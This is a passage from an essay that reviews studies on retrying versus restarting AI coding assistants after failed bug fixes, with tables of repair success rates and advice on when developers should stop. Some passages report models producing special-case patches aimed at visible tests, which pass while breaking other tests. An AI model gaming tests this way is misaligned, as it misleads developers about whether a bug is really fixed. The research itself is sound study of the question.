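E(t) = E₀ · exp(−λt)

When debugging effectiveness decays exponentially at a rate of λ per attempt, it halves every ln 2/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, which gives a half-life of 1.5 attempts. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

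The word "lose" assumes that the assistant's ability declines, which the curve can't establish. In the invented example, the assistant loses no ability, but fitting the same curve through its first and third success rates gives a λ of about 0.61. If we count the fixes as a share of all 100 bugs instead of the unsolved ones, λ is about 1.04. Both values fall within the range of 0.46 to 1.33 for the 13 models whose results fit the curve best, so an assistant with no memory of its failures could get an ordinary score.

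The models are also old, and the problems are easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 154 of the 164 problems on its first attempt and nearly all the rest on its second, which left too few failures to fit a curve. Current assistants would presumably fail even less often.

Selection can also mislead researchers who compare retries with a simple prediction. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models a first attempt that succeeds with probability p₀ and later ones, with the failed attempt still in the context, that succeed with a lower probability p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then:

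1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

The model's result that clean restarts need fewer attempts depends on its assumption that p₁ is lower. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports, from its fit to SWE-Bench Verified data, that the usual assumption of independent retries overstates the success rate within three attempts by 17.4 points. This error does not by itself show that failed attempts cause harm, because selection alone can produce one as large. In the invented example, where selection is the only cause, someone who assumed that every attempt succeeds 45% of the time would predict that three attempts fix 83% of the bugs, but they actually fix 63%, an error of 20 points.

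### Fresh starts with the same number of attempts

The second half of Adnan and Kuhn's paper contains better evidence. They gave each model a fresh start when the fitted curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%. Those points came after one and two debugging attempts for Llama 3.1 8B, and after two and four for Qwen2.5-Coder. The total stayed at six attempts, with or without the fresh start.

| Model | Solved without a fresh start | Fresh start at 50% decay | Fresh start at 80% decay |
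|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

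This comparison mostly avoids the selection problem, because the model works on the same problems with the same number of attempts either way. Fresh starts did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the model solved just one fewer problem in each of the other two. Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more problems with an early fresh start, a gain that hard problems alone can't explain.

Why fresh starts help is less clear. Adnan and Kuhn give no confidence intervals, and they tested the restart points on the same problems they used to choose them. A fresh start also changes the task from repairing a program to writing a new one, and small models may be better at writing even if seeing the old program doesn't hurt them. HumanEval also suits fresh starts unusually well because each problem statement contains everything the model needs, whereas an agent that starts again in a large project loses what it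 has learned about the code.

### Further rounds of repair

Later repair studies measure how much each extra attempt adds. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, repair each failed program up to four times. Each repair prompt contained the problem, the latest program and its error message, but nothing from earlier rounds.

Across all seven models, first attempts solved 80% of the HumanEval problems. The first repair fixed 34% of the failures, the second fixed 14% of those that remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. Failed attempts accumulating in the prompt can't explain this decline, because every repair prompt contained only one. Selection can explain much of it, since easier bugs tend to be fixed first, leaving the harder ones. Some models may also have been repeating the same answer, because Arimbur had them always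 choose the most likely next word. A model that returned its faulty program unchanged would then receive the same prompt again and probably give the same answer.

For four of the models, Arimbur compared this kind of repair with five independent attempts at each problem:

| Model | First attempt and up to four repairs | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
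| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better without its failed program and error message, and the others did as well or better with them. Llama 3.1 8B also gained the most from Adnan and Kuhn's fresh starts. But the independent attempts used more randomness in choosing words, so the failed program wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. The gaps are also only four to six problems.

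Repair also helped all four models that Arimbur tried on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. But the test had only 50 problems, and two of the models each solved just one more after repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving none to solving eight, though some of its first programs may have failed only because of the required input and output format.

Individual cases show how hard it is to tell from a session's errors whether it will fail. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick gave a wrong answer, used an undefined name, gave two more wrong answers and then ran out of time. Arimbur calls this "thrashing". But Llama 4 Scout also switched between two kinds of error on another problem, and its fourth program was correct.

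In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran four published tools and a simple baseline with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs. The tasks included writing code, writing tests and translating programs. The first three or four repairs produced most of the improvement, and the gains fell to nearly zero after five to seven. The researchers didn't test starting over, so their results can show when more attempts stop helping but not why.

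In one of their comparisons, the first repair by the tool OpenCodeInterpreter raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and by 871% when it left them out. Most of the larger gain came from telling the model what the program was supposed to do, so an early repair can be much more valuable when it gives the model new information.

### Long runs and hard tasks

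Developers can also mistake a long run for a sign that an agent is failing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs from 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer overall than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

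The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, and agents both take longer and fail more often on hard ones. The second compares different agents on the same task, since each agent tried each task only once. More capable agents may also be more thorough. So the reversal shows that a long run isn't necessarily a bad sign, but not that a given agent would do better if it kept going.

A developer also can't judge difficulty by the size of the fix. All 19 agents failed on 12 tasks that needed changes to at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that four of these would take less than 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures on ten of the 12 tasks to poor judgment about where in the program's design to make the change. Clearing the conversation wouldn't obviously improve that judgment.

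*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, using 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. Outcomes clustered strongly by task, with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 (1 would mean that all runs on a task end the same way). The paper also tested whether the first 20,000 tokens of a run could predict its success. Given one successful and one failed run on the same task, the predictors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

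The researchers also used the recorded runs to simulate restarts under a total limit of 75,000 tokens. After 20,000 tokens, they stopped the half of the active runs with the lowest predicted chance of success and replaced each with another run on the same task. Letting the original runs continue solved between 4.6 and 8.1 percentage points more tasks than restarting. A restart wastes the tokens already used, and the agent has to explore the project again. The result is evidence against giving up early because a run looks unlikely to succeed. It is little evidence about a session in which the user has already rejected two fixes, because the simulation stopped unfinished runs rather than runs in which a fix had already failed.

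### Real bugs with and without the failed attempt

Ye and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether failed attempts cause more failures. After each of GPT-5.4 mini's 181 failures, they restored the original code and ran the model again under five conditions. The model received either nothing from the failed attempt, a shortened transcript of it, a lesson the model had written about it, an automatic digest of the test results, or both the lesson and the digest. They later checked whether the successful patches broke any other test that the developers' fix passes.

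| Information from the failed attempt | Passed the bug's tests | Passed them and broke no other test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Test digest | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Showing the transcript of the failed attempt raised the success rate by 9.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +18.9). The gain could be due to chance, but a large loss is very unlikely, which suggests that seeing a failed attempt doesn't generally do serious damage. GPT-5.4 also did better with the transcript, by 10.6 points, but with only 85 failures the interval is too wide to rule out harm.

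Much of the gain came from retries that would otherwise have ended without an edit. With no information about the earlier attempt, GPT-5.4 mini left the source code unchanged in 31% of retries, compared with 14% when it had the transcript. Among retries that edited the right file, the success rates were almost the same, at 44% and 46%. Telling the model only that an earlier attempt had failed had no significant effect. The harness allowed only eight responses per attempt, and plain retries with a higher limit might end without an edit less often.

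The check for other broken tests is particularly relevant to special-casing. Among successful retries, 11 of 71 with a transcript broke another test, compared with 3 of 54 with no information and 3 of 67 with a lesson. This may be because seeing the failed test output encourages patches aimed at those tests. Ye and colleagues caution that they added this check after seeing the main results and that the counts are small. Many of the broken tests concerned formatting or timing, and the pattern weakened when the researchers excluded them.

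Other recent experiments also give little support to fresh starts as a general remedy. In *PAUSE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a repair plan for each of 223 failed tasks. Agents that continued from their existing work with the plan recovered 79 tasks, and agents that started over with the same plan recovered 81. Starting over took twice as many model calls, even with the plan as a head start. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested clearing the context on tasks that agents had failed five times. None of the 20 runs with a cleared context succeeded, compared with one of 20 without clearing. The agents' earlier edits stayed in the project, so this was only a partial fresh start, and 20 runs are too few to detect a modest benefit.

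Restarting may work better when the new attempt keeps useful work from the old one than when it starts from nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that stopped weak runs and passed their code edits to a new attempt, raising an agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. When the new attempt started without those edits or anything else from the old run, the rate was 66.8%.

Most of the evidence that earlier errors do harm comes from other kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues compared the same problems with and without wrong solutions in the context, so differences in difficulty can't explain the loss of accuracy they found. But their wrong solutions contained little that would help with the next attempt, whereas an agent's transcript also contains test output and file contents. The overall effect of a failed attempt probably depends on whether this information helps more than the wrong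 solution hurts, which may vary by model and bug.

In Gumaan's experiments with very small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, a fresh start could also bring back the same mistake. When a failed command appeared in the context, the estimated chance that the model would choose it again from four options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. But deleting the failure and trying again led to exact repeats even more often, because a model that always picks the most likely words gives the same answer to the same prompt. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed most of the bias. Coding assistants are far larger and usually choose their words with some randomness, so they may behave differently. It still seems reasonable for a new conversation to contain something that the first one didn't.

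### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers could take sessions in which the assistant's second fix has just failed and restore the original code in each. They would then give the assistant the same number of further attempts under each of four conditions. It would keep the failed conversation in the first, receive only the bug report in the second, and receive another model's failed conversation about the same bug in the third. In the fourth, it would receive the test output and relevant files but none of the failed edits, to separate the effect of useful information from the influence of a wrong solution.

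The researchers would judge the patches with held-out tests and count the special cases. The main possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Success rises when the failed conversation is gone | The failed attempts mislead the model |
| Success is equally low under every condition | The bug is too hard for the model, or some information is missing |
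| Success falls when the failed conversation is gone | The information in it outweighs any harm |
| The model's own failures do harm but another model's don't | The harm comes from something specific to the model's own output |
| Success is highest with the test output and files alone | The information helps and the failed edits do harm |

Restoring the code is essential because an assistant with an empty conversation would otherwise still find its earlier special cases in the files. A second version of the experiment could keep those edits to measure their effect separately.

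Parts of this experiment have already been done. Ye and colleagues compared keeping and removing the record, but only after a single failure. Cheng and colleagues often gave models wrong solutions written by other models, but not in tasks that involved repairing real projects. None of the studies above combines all the conditions.

Ye and colleagues estimate that the experiment would need about 106 to 210 bugs on which the model fails at least once to detect a difference of 7 percentage points, and about 52 to 103 to detect a difference of 10 points. Running more attempts on fewer bugs would help less than adding bugs, because attempts on the same bug tend to end the same way. In their main experiment, 63 of the 181 failures had no successful retry under any of the five conditions, and 17 had a successful retry under all of them.

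### When to stop

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on its chance of success and on how long the developer needs to check it. If p is the chance of success, T the time a correct fix would save, and c the time needed to check an attempt, another attempt pays off on average when:

p × T > c

Suppose the developer could fix a bug by hand in an hour and needs ten minutes to check each patch. With the success rates from the invented example, a second attempt saves an average of 14 minutes of fixing, which is more than the check takes, so it is worth trying. A third saves only eight, so the developer should stop after two failures. If reliable tests can check a patch in one minute, many more attempts are worthwhile. If the tests are weak, extra attempts also give the assistant more chances to find a special case that happens to pass.

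A developer who checks patches by hand can reasonably allow two failed fixes. After the first, the assistant can continue in the same conversation if the developer adds something new, such as another failing input or the expected result. A fix counts as failed if another input fails from the same cause, even if the originally reported input now works.

After the second failed fix, the developer should stop asking for edits and restore the code to how it was before the failed fixes. They should then start a new conversation with the original report, all the failing inputs and their expected results, and a short description of what the earlier attempts got wrong. It doesn't need to include the failed code. If this attempt fails too, rewording the request again probably won't help. The developer should look for a missing fact, try a stronger model or fix the bug by hand.

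There is a strong case for an early limit on attempts, because returns fell quickly in both repair studies and selection would also make them fall. The exact limit depends on the cost of further attempts. The advice to start a new conversation is much less certain. It rests mainly on gains by small models on short problems, and on the lesson doing slightly better than the transcript when Ye and colleagues also counted other broken tests. A developer has good reason to continue in the same conversation if the assistant has learned a lot about a large project and is still learning about the bug.

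The rule doesn't apply to an agent that is still reading files and running tests before its first fix, because a long run is weak evidence of failure. In the price parser example, the rule would stop the assistant after it adds the branch for "1,299", when the German supplier's price shows that the second fix has failed. The new conversation would begin with all three prices and their sources, which should be enough for the assistant to look for the number format or ask for it.
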